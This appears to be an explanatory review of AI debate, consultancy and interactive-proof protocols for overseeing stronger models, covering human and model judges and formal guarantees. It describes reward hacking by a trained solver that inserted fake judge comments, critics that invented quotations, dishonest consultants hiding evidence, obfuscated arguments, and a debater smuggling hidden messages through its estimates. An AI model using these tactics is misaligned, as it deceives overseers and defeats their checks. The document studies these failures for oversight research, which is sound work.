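The best possible score is 0, and a judge who says 50% and leaves at once gets −1. A judge who puts 90% on an answer gets −0.15 if it is right and −3.32 if it is wrong, so judges do best by reporting what they believe. The second term, a penalty for each round, keeps judges from asking questions until they have seen the whole story. If a judge is 90% sure of the right answer, another round raises their score only if it makes them more than about 93% sure. Each expert's score depended on how much probability the judge gave to that expert's answer, whether or not it was right.

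### One expert or two

Michael and colleagues recruited 19 people, 12 of them from New York University's debate team, to take turns as experts and judges. Judges picked the right answer in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies (p = 0.04). Debates averaged 2.7 rounds, compared with 4.0 for consultancies.

Judges in consultancies scored −1.24 on average, which is worse than they would have scored by answering 50% and ending the session immediately. They were right about three times in four, but they were so often confident when wrong that their average would have been no better than −1 even without the penalty for length.

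Consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that the judge got wrong, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46% of the debates that the judge got wrong, the honest debater had failed to make good use of the evidence. These last two percentages are rough because each is based on only about 25 mistakes, but they suggest that more skilful experts would make debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate.

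Results with GPT-4 as the expert fit this idea. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies, so the advantage of debate disappeared. GPT-4 argued unconvincingly for wrong answers. Judges got the question right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer, compared with 74% when it defended the right one.

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, tested the idea on the same kind of question. They had a model write up to 16 versions of each argument, and a second model chose the most convincing. Making debaters more convincing in this way made a model judge more accurate, but doing the same with consultants made it less accurate. Convincing arguments helped both sides of a debate, but they helped the right side more, probably because it had better evidence to choose from. With the most convincing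 experts, human judges answered 88% of questions correctly in debate and 78% in consultancy, compared with 60% without an expert.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) similarly found that judges were 4 percentage points more accurate with debaters trained to win. Training consultants to win made no difference to accuracy.

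### Does it help to ask questions?

Debate might work better because the judge hears both sides, or because there are two debaters to question. To separate these explanations, Khan and colleagues ran one version of debate in which human judges read a finished transcript and another in which they could question the debaters after each round. Accuracy was the same in both, which surprised the researchers because questions let a judge steer the debate towards whatever they are least sure about. When the judges were models, accuracy was lower with questions than without.

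Khan and colleagues also found no significant difference between having a person question the consultant and having the person read a transcript in which GPT-4-Turbo asked the questions. They didn't have people judge a consultancy with no questions, so this doesn't show that questions are worthless. With model judges, accuracy in consultancy rose with the number of rounds, and the researchers suggest that asking more questions made the judge less inclined to defer to the consultant.

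Arnesen and colleagues also had judges read two separate consultancies, one for each answer, in which neither consultant saw the other's arguments. The judges were 77% accurate, close to their accuracy with debate. Most of the benefit of debate in that experiment seems to have come from seeing evidence for both answers. The models may also just have been bad at rebutting each other.

Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent experiment with human judges, reported in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They tested 507 people in five conditions, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. Each person chose between two statements about a technology, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only funded research into them. After seeing a debate or a consultancy, each person chose again.

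In the main debate condition, 92 people read a ready-made transcript and couldn't ask questions. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). In the consultancy condition, 80 people questioned the model themselves in a chat, and their accuracy went from 51.25% to 48.75%. Yet their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, compared with a rise from 58 to 68 in the debate condition.

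| Experts | Judges | Accuracy with one expert | Accuracy with two | Could the judge question the two? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (Michael and colleagues) | People | 74% | 84% | Yes |
| GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | People | 80% | 78% | Yes |
| GPT-4-Turbo (Khan and colleagues) | People | 78% | 88% | In one of two versions |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Carro and colleagues) | People | 49% | 58% | No |

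The result from Carro and colleagues is weaker than it looks. The debate group started below 50% accuracy, so its members could have improved by guessing at random, and their final accuracy has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 47% to 68%, which includes 50%. But random guessing would have lost about 19 of the 38 right answers the group started with. Only 4 people switched away from a right answer, while 19 switched to one. In the consultancy group, 16 people switched to the right answer and 18 switched away from it.

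Only the people who heard from one expert could ask questions, so the experiment can't isolate what the questions contributed. It does show that being able to ask them wasn't enough to make up for hearing only one side.

Voting may help. When Carro and colleagues grouped people who had read the same debate into threes and weighted their votes by confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. In another condition, people discussed the debate before giving a final answer, but the discussion did not improve accuracy (63.0% before and 62.2% after).

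The participants mostly had weak opinions about these technologies. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied COVID-19 and climate change, on which people usually have stronger views. They also concluded that debate is promising. According to Carro and colleagues, the human judges in that study improved less, although they were more accurate to begin with.

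### Why questioning one expert fails

Suppose the question is why a captain turned his ship around, and the consultant has to defend the wrong answer, that he was running out of fuel. The consultant can quote three genuine passages about the fuel gauge. Near the end of the story, the captain admits in a letter that he was afraid. The judge could settle the matter by asking about the letter, but doesn't know it exists. If the judge asks whether anything in the story contradicts the consultant's answer, the consultant says no, but an honest consultant defending the right answer would often say no too.

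Khan and colleagues found this problem in 74% of the consultancies that human judges got wrong. The judges often tried and failed to get the missing evidence, and then couldn't tell whether the consultant was hiding something or there was nothing to find. Only 14% of the mistakes involved a judge who trusted a consultant with no plausible evidence. So telling judges to be more suspicious wouldn't help much, and it could make them reject honest consultants.

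An examiner in a viva is in a much better position than a non-expert questioning an expert model. The AI examiner at Bar-Ilan, for example, had the student's program and could ask about any line. Follow-up questions like those Turing's interrogator asks can expose someone who has only memorised a few answers, but a consultant who has read the whole story can keep a false account consistent for a long time.

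A second expert solves much of this problem because they have also read the letter and want to quote it, so the judge doesn't have to know what to ask. In Khan and colleagues' debates, 67% of mistakes happened because the debater with the right answer chose poor quotations.

Debate still depends on evidence that the judge can trust. When Khan and colleagues removed the verified quotations, accuracy fell in both set-ups, since an expert could then invent a different story. For the same reason, questioning a single expert should work better when the judge can check the replies. For example, someone who asks a model what its program will do with an empty file can check the answer by running the program on one, though they still need to think of that case themselves.

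### When the judge can see everything

The judges in the story experiments lacked information, but a judge may instead have all the information and lack the skill to use it. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) covered tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge can read the whole problem. According to Carro and colleagues' summary, debate on these tasks helped little compared with letting the judge answer alone, and it could lower accuracy if the judge was much weaker than the debaters or was the same model as them.

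Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, examined when debate helps a judge of this kind. A strong model solved a programming problem or a visual puzzle. The same model, acting as critic, then said whether it agreed with the solution and why, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In the consultancy version, the solver explained its answer and there was no critic. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) added mathematics problems. Across the full set of tasks, the critic significantly improved accuracy in five of eight combinations of models and tasks, by between 2.5 and 10.9 percentage points.

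Elasky and colleagues think the critic helps when it is better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checks what the critic says. Judges that didn't benefit tended to summarise the arguments instead of checking them. Even a judge that benefited may have been copying the critic. In one successful pair, the judge's recall (a measure of how many solutions it labels correctly) was 0.88 when the critic was right and 0.47 when the critic was wrong. Some of that fall is probably due to harder problems, which critics are more likely to get wrong.

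Judges did about as well with the solution and one critique as with a full debate. In a small pilot, letting the judge ask questions also had no significant effect on accuracy, so Elasky and colleagues left questions out of the main experiment.

A commenter on Elasky and colleagues' results objected that their setup is a "scaffolded grader" and not an adversarial debate, because nobody has to oppose a solution they agree with. Elasky and colleagues accept that it isn't adversarial. Their results are evidence that a second opinion helps, but not that a judge can find the right answer when two experts are willing to mislead the judge to win.

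### People and models as judges

Human judges were more accurate than model judges in Khan and colleagues' experiment, both in debate (88% against 76%) and in consultancy (78% against 54%). The model judges favoured longer arguments, sometimes accepted quotations that the software hadn't verified, and could change their verdict when the researchers swapped the order of the answers. They were also overconfident, while people judging debates were slightly underconfident.

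Carro and colleagues found that models were much more accurate than people, mostly because the models could already answer the questions before reading a debate. Reading the debate had mixed effects.

| Model judge | Accuracy before the debate | After |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
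| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the rise for GPT-5.2 and the fall for Gemma were statistically significant. Gemma is a very small model, and after reading the debates it did no better than chance. Claude Sonnet 4 also got worse after consultancies, falling from 84.4% to 76.6%. A judge that is already 85% accurate can learn little from a debate about well-known facts, but a persuasive argument for the wrong side can make it much less accurate.

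Carro and colleagues also instructed models to hold false beliefs, to see whether debate could correct them. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 3.5% to 20.2%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 13.1% to 8.1%. These figures are hard to interpret because the models were told to keep the belief but also to change their minds if the arguments were good enough. A model that ignored a good argument may only have been following the instruction to keep its belief.

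### Training models against a judge

Most of these experiments did not train the expert on the judge's verdicts. Developers would, which would give the expert many chances to learn what fools the judge, a problem called reward hacking. *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (Gould, Martin and colleagues, 2026) imitated this effect without training by having a model write up to 20 answers and submitting the one most likely to win. The submitted answers won more often but were right less often. Adding a critic removed this effect, though the study used only 10 coding questions.

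In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model to solve competition mathematics problems, with a weaker Gemini model as a judge that didn't change during training. (RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, where an AI judge decides how much reward each answer earns.) The judge voted eight times on each solution, and the solver's reward was the share of votes saying that its final answer was right. In the debate version, the model also learned to play a critic, who argued against the solution and earned one minus the solver's reward. If six of the eight votes favoured the solver, the solver got 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used the real answers only to measure accuracy.

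Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy fell. It learned to add fake judge comments to its solutions. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained them. Over the full training run, the judge's own responses shrank from 3,000 words to 500.

Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one. With the critic, it then stayed near its peak. Training directly on the right answers reached 77.3%, so the critic closed about 45% of the gap. The gain is small, but the stability is valuable because a developer who doesn't have the right answers can't see when accuracy starts to fall, and so wouldn't know when to stop training.

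The critic also learned tricks. In early trials it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, until the researchers limited it to 150 words. That limit also prevents it from explaining a subtle mistake properly. The critic was instructed to confirm correct solutions, but its reward depended on winning, and it learned to quibble about the wording of the problem instead. It made up quotations when the researchers deliberately weakened the judge. Letting the solver reply helped this weakened judge. Replies made no difference for Elasky and colleagues, whose models hadn't been trained to win, so replies may be more useful once critics have learned to mislead the judge.

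Kenton and colleagues think that debaters will learn to exploit the judge by default unless researchers restrict them. They describe a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues in which debate training made solutions more accurate, but the critic increasingly fooled the judge with false objections. Kenton and colleagues suspect the results differ because Wells and colleagues used easier problems, which their model could mostly solve already, and had to limit how long it could think. Both experiments used mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong. A judge may find it much harder to resist a persuasive argument about whether a research plan is good.

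### Assigned lies and ordinary mistakes

Consultants in these experiments are told to defend the wrong answer half the time. A model in ordinary use is usually meant to give the right answer and is often right much more than half the time, so the experiments may understate how well questioning works.

Dishonest human consultants fooled Michael and colleagues' judges 40% of the time. If half the consultants were honest, the judges' overall accuracy of 74% means that they believed about 88% of the honest ones. Suppose the same judges questioned an expert who is right 95% of the time, and believed right and wrong answers at the same rates. Of all the expert's answers, they would accept 2% that were wrong and reject about 11% that were right. Their accuracy would be about 87%, compared with 95% if they believed everything the expert said. In practice, judges would probably be less suspicious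 of an expert they knew to be so reliable.

Ordinary mistakes may also be easier to find by questioning, because a model making an honest mistake isn't hiding the evidence against its answer. A judge who asks for the strongest objection might get it. But the model may be unable to give one, and an honest mistake doesn't involve the clumsy lies that exposed GPT-4.

A second expert model may not catch the first one's mistake, since two copies of a model can make the same mistake. Assigning sides in a debate ensures that someone defends the right answer. In an earlier experiment by Elasky and Nakasako, the participants chose their own positions, and debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. When both participants were wrong, judges tended to accept whatever sounded plausible. The critics in the later experiments came from the same family of models as the judges, so they may have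 shared some blind spots.

Assigning a model wrong answers to defend is meant to simulate a model that has learned to convince people whether or not it is right, which is worse than one that makes ordinary mistakes. In *Open consultancy*, Roger (2024) argues that it would be safe to let even a scheming model choose which answer to defend, as long as developers train it to be as convincing as possible. This makes sense if the truth is usually the easiest answer to defend. A commenter on *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* wanted to see whether a consultant trained this way would eventually argue for answers it thought were wrong.

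The version of Kenton and colleagues' experiment without a critic comes close to that test. The solver chose its own answers and was trained only to convince the judge. It became more accurate at first, as Roger would expect, but later learned to impersonate the judge, which worked better. This shows that a model can learn to defend wrong answers persuasively without anybody assigning them, though it doesn't show that the solver knew its answers were wrong.

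In another test, Kenton and colleagues told the solver to give wrong answers. Early in training it did, though it sometimes wrote that it was supposed to. With further training it ignored the instruction and solved the problems, because right answers were easier to defend. Training seems to remove the wrong answers that a judge can catch, so those that remain will tend to be ones that the same judge misses. If an experimenter assigns wrong answers at random, the judge sees both kinds. That may be harder than questioning today's models but easier than questioning a model that has trained against the same judge for a long time.

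## What guarantees can a questioning protocol give?

The results of those experiments depend on which judges and models the researchers used. A developer would like a limit on how often any model can fool the judge, including models far more capable than those tested so far. Computer scientists have proved limits of this kind since the 1980s for a type of questioning they call an interactive proof.

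In an interactive proof, a verifier with limited computing power questions a prover with unlimited computing power, then accepts or rejects the prover's claim. The protocol is sound if the verifier rarely accepts a false claim, however cleverly the prover answers. It is complete if the verifier usually accepts a true claim from an honest prover. The verifier normally picks questions at random, because a prover who knew them in advance would only need to prepare answers to those questions.

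### Checking a schedule at random

*Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) applies this idea to a person questioning a language model. In its main example, a model has drawn up a conference schedule and claims that it has no conflicts. The organiser lists every requirement that must hold for the claim to be true, such as that the two sessions with a speaker called Lee don't overlap. They then pick one requirement at random, ask the model to point to the relevant entries, and compare those entries with the original records. If Lee's keynote runs from 10:00 to 10:30 and Lee's panel starts at 10:15, the schedule fails this check whatever the model says.

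Suppose the schedule breaks one of 20 requirements. A random check misses the broken one 95% of the time, so the schedule's chance of passing 60 checks is 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%. An organiser who insists on 60 passes will therefore rarely accept a bad schedule.

The organiser will often reject an honest model. If the model answers each check adequately 99% of the time, it has only a 55% chance (0.99⁶⁰) of passing all 60. If the organiser also gets one comparison in 100 wrong, and every mistake leads to a rejection, the chance falls to 30%.

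In this case, the organiser would do better to check all 20 requirements once. This would always expose the broken one if the organiser made no mistakes, and the honest model would pass 82% of the time. Random checks are inefficient when a claim can be false in just one place. For a schedule with 100 requirements and an organiser who does 90% of checks correctly, Zhang and colleagues calculate that keeping false acceptances to 5% would take at least 332 passes. Even a perfect schedule would almost certainly fail a check before reaching that number.

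Random checks are much more likely to catch a false claim when the claim would fail many of them. Suppose a model outputs C as the product of two matrices (grids of numbers), A and B. The verifier can pick a random column t of zeros and ones and check whether A(Bt) equals Ct, which takes less work than multiplying A by B. If C is wrong anywhere, the two sides differ at least half the time, so a wrong answer has at most a 1 in 32 chance of passing five independent checks.

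Zhang and colleagues compare five of these checks with multiplying two 20-by-20 matrices in full. They assume that a person would make a mistake in the full calculation about 6% of the time, which is too often if the target is to accept at most 5% of false claims. The five checks meet that target and also accept at least 90% of true claims. Four checks would accept too many false claims, and six could not be guaranteed to accept 90% of true ones. But nobody has measured how mentally demanding the full calculation is, and if it were half as demanding as they assume, it would meet both targets too.

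### Two theorems and what they leave out

Zhang and colleagues' theorem on soundness says that the verifier can keep the chance of ever accepting a false claim below any chosen level, δ. Let q be the highest chance that a false claim passes a correctly performed check, and c the lowest chance that the person performs the check correctly. A false claim then passes with probability at most

1 − c(1 − q).

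The verifier starts with an evidence score of 1 and divides it by a set number below 1 after each pass. One failure means rejection, and a score of 1/δ means acceptance, where δ is the maximum allowed chance of wrongful acceptance. With 20 requirements and no human error, the set number is 0.95, so it takes 59 passes to reach the score of 20 needed for δ = 5%. This limit on wrongful acceptance holds even if the model adapts its answers to everything the verifier has asked.

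The completeness theorem gives a minimum chance of accepting a true claim. This minimum is the chance that the model answers adequately times the chance that the person checks correctly, multiplied across all the checks needed. The 55% and 30% figures come from this calculation.

The theorems don't supply any of these probabilities. For the schedule, q follows from having a complete list and drawing from it at random. A value for c is much harder to justify because it has to hold after any conversation, including one where the model presents accurate records in a deliberately confusing way. A success rate averaged over study participants wouldn't be enough. The claim must also be definitely true or false, which rules out many questions about whether a plan is sensible.

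Follow-up questions make a viva useful, but they add nothing to this protocol's guarantee unless someone can say how often a false claim would fail them. The organiser can still ask them, but each round must keep a fixed chance of drawing a requirement at random. If only one round in five is random, the number of passes needed rises from 332 to 1,663.

Zhang and colleagues also report simulations in which a second model took the person's place and could accept, reject or challenge the first model's answer. The questions came from GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, and from the harder *Humanity's Last Exam*.

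| Answering model and questioning model | Questions | Wrong first answers accepted unchanged | Right first answers accepted unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | GPQA Diamond | 15% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.4-mini | GPQA Diamond | 4% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | GPQA Diamond | 3 of 8 | 57% |
| Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5 | *Humanity's Last Exam* | 32% | 25% |
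| GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro | *Humanity's Last Exam* | 37% | 73% |

Haiku's acceptance was good evidence on the easier questions but no evidence on the harder ones. When the researchers told Sonnet to defend wrong answers to the GPQA questions, Haiku accepted 6% of them. It accepted 9% when they also told Sonnet that it was facing a smaller model, but the difference could be due to chance.

These figures don't test the theorems, because the questioning models made up their own questions without a list of checks, their odds of catching a mistake were unknown, and no person took part. If anything, the results for Haiku on the harder exam illustrate why the theorems require known odds.

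### Why a second prover helps

The organiser can check a schedule against records. Other work, such as a legal contract, involves questions that only human judgement can settle, such as whether a clause is clear. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) explains that the most powerful results about interactive proofs do not apply to such work. Under a theorem from 1992, a single prover can convince a weak verifier of the result of any computation that needs only a moderate amount of memory, even if the computation takes exponentially long. The theorem fails if the computation has to consult a black box, meaning something that gives answers but whose workings nobody can inspect, and human judgement is a black box in this sense.

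Adding a second prover, who wins by exposing the first one's mistakes, avoids the difficulty. In the original 2018 proposal for AI debate, debater A states what the computation looks like at its halfway point, and debater B says which half contains a mistake. They repeat this with the chosen half. Twenty rounds reduce a million-step computation to a single step, which is all the judge has to check.

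This works well for computations, but less well for arguments in ordinary language, where terms can be ambiguous. In *Writeup*, Barnes, Christiano and colleagues describe debates on tricky physics puzzles that they ran at OpenAI in 2019 with human debaters. In one, a dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, "its displacement increases, so the water spills over". If the opponent denied that the displacement increased, the debater could say that "the iceberg" meant only the ice. If the opponent denied that the water would spill, the debater could say that it meant the ice and the air together. Neither meaning supports the whole argument, but it was hard to show this to a judge in a few hundred characters.

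### Cross-examination

Barnes and colleagues use prime numbers to explain their solution. A dishonest debater claims there are five primes up to 10, although there are only four (2, 3, 5 and 7). To support this, the debater says there are three primes up to 5 and two between 5 and 10. If challenged on the lower half, the debater lists 2, 3 and 5. If challenged on the upper half, the debater lists 5 and 7, which is correct if "between" includes 5. The debater has counted 5 in both halves, but a judge who looks at only one of them won't notice.

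Cross-examination lets the opponent question a copy of the debater from the moment it made the claim. The opponent asks what "between 5 and 10" means, and the copy replies, "more than 5 and at most 10." Only 7 fits, so the opponent challenges the upper half and wins. If the copy had included 5, the opponent would have challenged the addition instead. If several copies had given different definitions, the opponent could have shown the judge the contradiction.

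The copy mustn't know which half the opponent will challenge, or it could pick whichever definition was convenient. Copies that could communicate could also coordinate their answers, so they must be kept separate. Both conditions are easy to meet with a language model, since the opponent can run the same model again without the later messages.

Nobody can question separate copies of a person. The nearest equivalent is to question members of a group separately, as Vrij and colleagues did in their study of lying. But group members may disagree because they know different things. Copies of a model start with the same knowledge, so a disagreement between them is harder to excuse.

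Barnes and colleagues also designed, but hadn't tested, a version for human debaters in teams of two. One partner leaves the room and later answers the disputed question using only what the team had written up to the time of the claim. The opposing team wins if it can tell this answer from the one given during the debate. A commenter pointed out that a random guess would be right half the time, so any team that expected to lose the debate should demand this test. Another worry was that honest partners might disagree about a sufficiently obscure question.

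Barnes and colleagues say that cross-examination seemed to help in practice, but they give no accuracy figures. In theory, cross-examination lets debate settle many more problems, including those with exponentially long solutions, provided someone could check the solutions step by step. That result assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, which no real model has.

### Naming one faulty step

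Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras designed doubly-efficient debate for debaters with limited computing power. Debater A writes out the whole computation or argument. Debater B reads it and names one step that B claims is wrong. The verifier checks only that step and whatever it directly depends on. A wins if the step is right, and otherwise B wins.

For an argument with T steps, each debater needs about T log T time, not much more than it takes to work through the argument once. The verifier's work depends mostly on the length of a single question, and the number of human judgements doesn't grow with the length of the argument. If human judgement always gives the same answer to the same question, the honest debater always wins, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power.

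A second version allows for disagreement between people's judgements. Suppose a researcher asks for a review of whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out studies with clear methodological flaws. A excludes a study and estimates that 75% of people would call it flawed. If B objects, the verifier asks human raters, and A wins if the share who call the study flawed is close enough to 75%.

This version requires that the final result not be too sensitive to small changes in people's judgements. If shifting every judgement by one percentage point can shift the probability of the final answer by at most K points, the number of human judgements needed grows with K². In an argument with a million steps, K has to be well below 1,000 for the method to save the verifier any work.

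The number of judgements is constant but large. Even when K is 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million judgements of the disputed step, because it allows A's estimate to be off by only about a sixth of a percentage point. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose the constants to make the proof work, not to keep the number of judgements low, so a practical version could presumably use far fewer. The proof guarantees that the honest side wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate can raise that figure.

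The requirement for a full written argument is also hard to meet. A model may correctly predict that a plan will work without being able to write out every step in a form a person could check.

### Flaws that nobody can find

Returning to debates that examine one part of an argument at a time would avoid writing everything out. But in *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano found that dishonest debaters can exploit these debates even with cross-examination. In what they call the obfuscated arguments problem, the dishonest debater makes a long argument that both sides know must contain a flaw, but neither can find it.

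Their simplest example is about RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. A quick test shows it isn't prime, but neither debater can find its factors. The dishonest debater says it is prime, because it has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. The honest debater knows at least one of these claims is false but can't say which. If they pick one at random, the dishonest debater splits that part of the range the same way. If an argument has a million steps and a single flaw, an honest debater who has to guess at each of 20 splits has about a one-in-a-million chance of reaching the flaw.

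A judge can't simply reject arguments like this, because an honest debater may also need a long argument, and a dishonest opponent can claim that it has a flaw without pointing to one. Whether or not the flaw exists, the judge sees a complicated argument in which every step they check looks right.

The problem came up in real debates. In one about water squirting from two pipes, Barnes played both sides and used a principle linking a fluid's speed and pressure to argue for the wrong answer. She was fairly sure the argument was wrong, because the result would have allowed a perpetual motion machine, but as the honest debater she couldn't find the mistake. Barnes and Christiano think they could construct similar arguments for all the physics questions they were studying.

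They describe how a dishonest debater can build an argument that withstands cross-examination. In each round, the debater picks a supporting claim that would be useful if true and has about a 50% chance of being true even if the conclusion is false. After several rounds, either the debater is defending something true, or the argument rests on enough false claims to prove anything. Cross-examination can't reveal which claims are false because the debater doesn't know.

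Doubly-efficient debate avoids the problem because B has the whole argument and can check every step. Otherwise, Barnes and Christiano conclude, a judge can trust an argument only if someone searching it at random would probably find a flaw if the conclusion were false. The argument has to be short, or robust enough that it takes many mistakes to make the conclusion false. The organiser's schedule wasn't robust in this way, since one broken requirement out of 20 was enough to make it fail.

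### Putting odds on each claim

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) turns this observation into a protocol. The prover, Alice, divides her claim into smaller ones. The estimator, Bob, only gives the probability that each is true and doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a claim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. They repeat the process on that claim until they reach one that a person can judge. Alice earns more the further off Bob was, provided she got the direction right, and loses if she got it wrong.

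Suppose Alice hides one false claim among ten, and neither she nor Bob can tell which. Bob gives each claim a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, so on average she gains nothing. Bob can also say that exactly one of the ten is false, and therefore that Alice's conclusion is false, without knowing which claim is wrong.

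This would let Bob defeat a good argument too, by being slightly doubtful about many true claims. The protocol therefore guarantees success to an honest Alice only if her argument is stable. If every smaller claim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability of

ρ × ε

of being wrong, for some fairly small number ρ. If a conclusion needs all of 20 claims to be true, ρ is 20. If it needs only a majority of studies to support it, and two thirds of them do, ρ is 4.

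Alice must also be able to answer every smaller claim in her argument correctly. Under these conditions, the paper proves that honest answers earn her a positive expected reward whatever Bob does. It also proves that a suitable Bob, who needs little more computing power than Alice, can keep her average reward low if she is dishonest, even if her argument is unstable. If training reaches the right kind of equilibrium, Alice answers nearly all questions correctly. An honest Alice who has only unstable arguments may lose, so the protocol gives up some true answers for safety.

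The published guarantees leave some practical difficulties. The computation Bob needs rises very steeply with the number of claims at each step, and by the paper's formula, going from five to ten would multiply it by about 65,000. Alice's guaranteed reward for honesty can also be tiny. With ρ = 4 and five layers of claims, it is 1/4,096, compared with gains or losses of up to 1 in the final round, so training noise could easily obscure it. An earlier version of the main theorem was wrong because of how it defined stability, and three of the paper's current authors found and corrected the error.

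### Sampling the claims that matter

In prover-estimator debate, the guarantee against dishonesty holds on average over many questions, and Bob's best strategy depends on Alice's. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) removes both limitations with a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice divides her claim into smaller claims and says which are true. Bob then either shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to mistakes in the smaller claims, in which case Alice loses, or picks one of them at random to pursue.

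Suppose Alice says that a statistical assumption is justified because 66 of the 99 published papers on it are sound and support it. If fewer than half actually are sound and support it, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a one-in-four chance of picking one she is wrong about. If Alice claimed only 50 supporting papers, one mistake would overturn the majority, so Bob could reject her argument as too sensitive to error.

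For other kinds of argument, Bob calculates how often to pick each claim from the way they combine. He always has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one when the conclusion is false. With d layers of claims, he catches Alice with probability at least

1/ρᵈ.

With ρ = 4 and five layers, one run of the protocol has a 1 in 1,024 chance of catching a false conclusion, so catching it 95% of the time would take about 3,100 runs. That is still far less work than checking everything at the bottom. If Alice divides every claim into 99, the bottom layer has about 9.5 billion claims.

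Li and colleagues prove that this works for each individual question, and that honesty is each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. This should make training easier, because neither debater has to adapt to a particular opponent.

They also prove that no protocol can do much better as long as human judgement remains a black box. In the example, being right 95% of the time, whether the conclusion is true or false, requires at least 922 judgements if each layer has a ρ of at least 4. That number includes judgements that Bob predicts for himself. Doubly-efficient debate could use a single judgement from a person, but Bob would have to go through all 9.5 billion claims.

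Problems like these don't always need a second debater. Li and colleagues describe another 2026 paper, by Chen, Kalai and Xi, in which a single prover can convince the verifier if the result would still hold when a small share of the judgements were wrong. But that protocol requires the whole computation to be fixed in advance, whereas Alice can decide how to divide each claim as the debate proceeds.

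### What the proofs assume about people

| Protocol | What the proof guarantees | What it assumes about the person |
|---|---|---|
| Random checks (Zhang and colleagues) | A false claim gets through with at most a chosen probability | They perform each check correctly with at least a known probability |
| Doubly-efficient debate, fixed judgements | The honest debater always wins | They always judge a single step correctly |
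| Doubly-efficient debate, varying judgements | The honest debater wins at least 60% of debates | People may disagree, but the share who say yes is itself correct |
| Prover-estimator debate | Alice is right on nearly all questions if training succeeds | Their judgement of the final claim is correct |
| Li and colleagues' protocol | Enough repetitions will almost certainly expose any false conclusion | Their judgement of the final claim is correct |

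Only Zhang and colleagues treat the truth as something the person can get wrong. In the debate protocols, human judgement defines the truth. If nearly all raters would mistakenly call a contract clause clear, a debater wins by predicting that answer. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say it is an open problem whether debate can still work when people are reliably wrong about some questions.

Even rare mistakes by human judges could make an honest Alice fail. If each of the 3,100 runs in the example ended with a person's judgement, and people misjudged one claim in 1,000 at random, an honest Alice would pass every run less than 5% of the time. Allowing a few losses wouldn't solve this, because a dishonest Alice might also lose only about one run in 1,000.

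In the experiments described earlier, people who judged whole debates were right between 58% and 88% of the time. Judging one small step should be easier, but there is some evidence against relying on this. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw only one step of an argument. The judgements of individual steps varied widely, and the combined verdict was unreliable. Barnes and Christiano found that judges often had to be at least 99% confident about a small claim for the honest debater to win, which they thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

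### A correct verdict with side effects

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) argue in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that a debate could do harm even if the judge makes no mistakes and reaches the right verdict, because a debater can usually win in several ways. For instance, someone debating whether a medicine works might pick sound studies that also make a competitor's product look dangerous. The judge would reach the right verdict about the medicine but come away with a slanted view of the competitor's product, which nobody had asked about.

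In the version of doubly-efficient debate with varying judgements, debater A estimates in each round how likely people are to say yes, and the verifier tolerates small errors. A can therefore shift its estimates slightly up or down to convey a hidden message without much risk of losing. Each round conveys very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, and the protocol is meant for long debates.

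The mathematics measures how much information about the hidden message the transcript contains, not whether a reader would notice it or change their mind. It is therefore stronger evidence that a debater could pass a message to another program reading the transcript than that a debater could manipulate a human judge. Holland and colleagues propose that B also look for errors in the same direction over many rounds. This adds work for the verifier and limits the shading of estimates, but it doesn't guarantee that the transcript contains no other hidden message.
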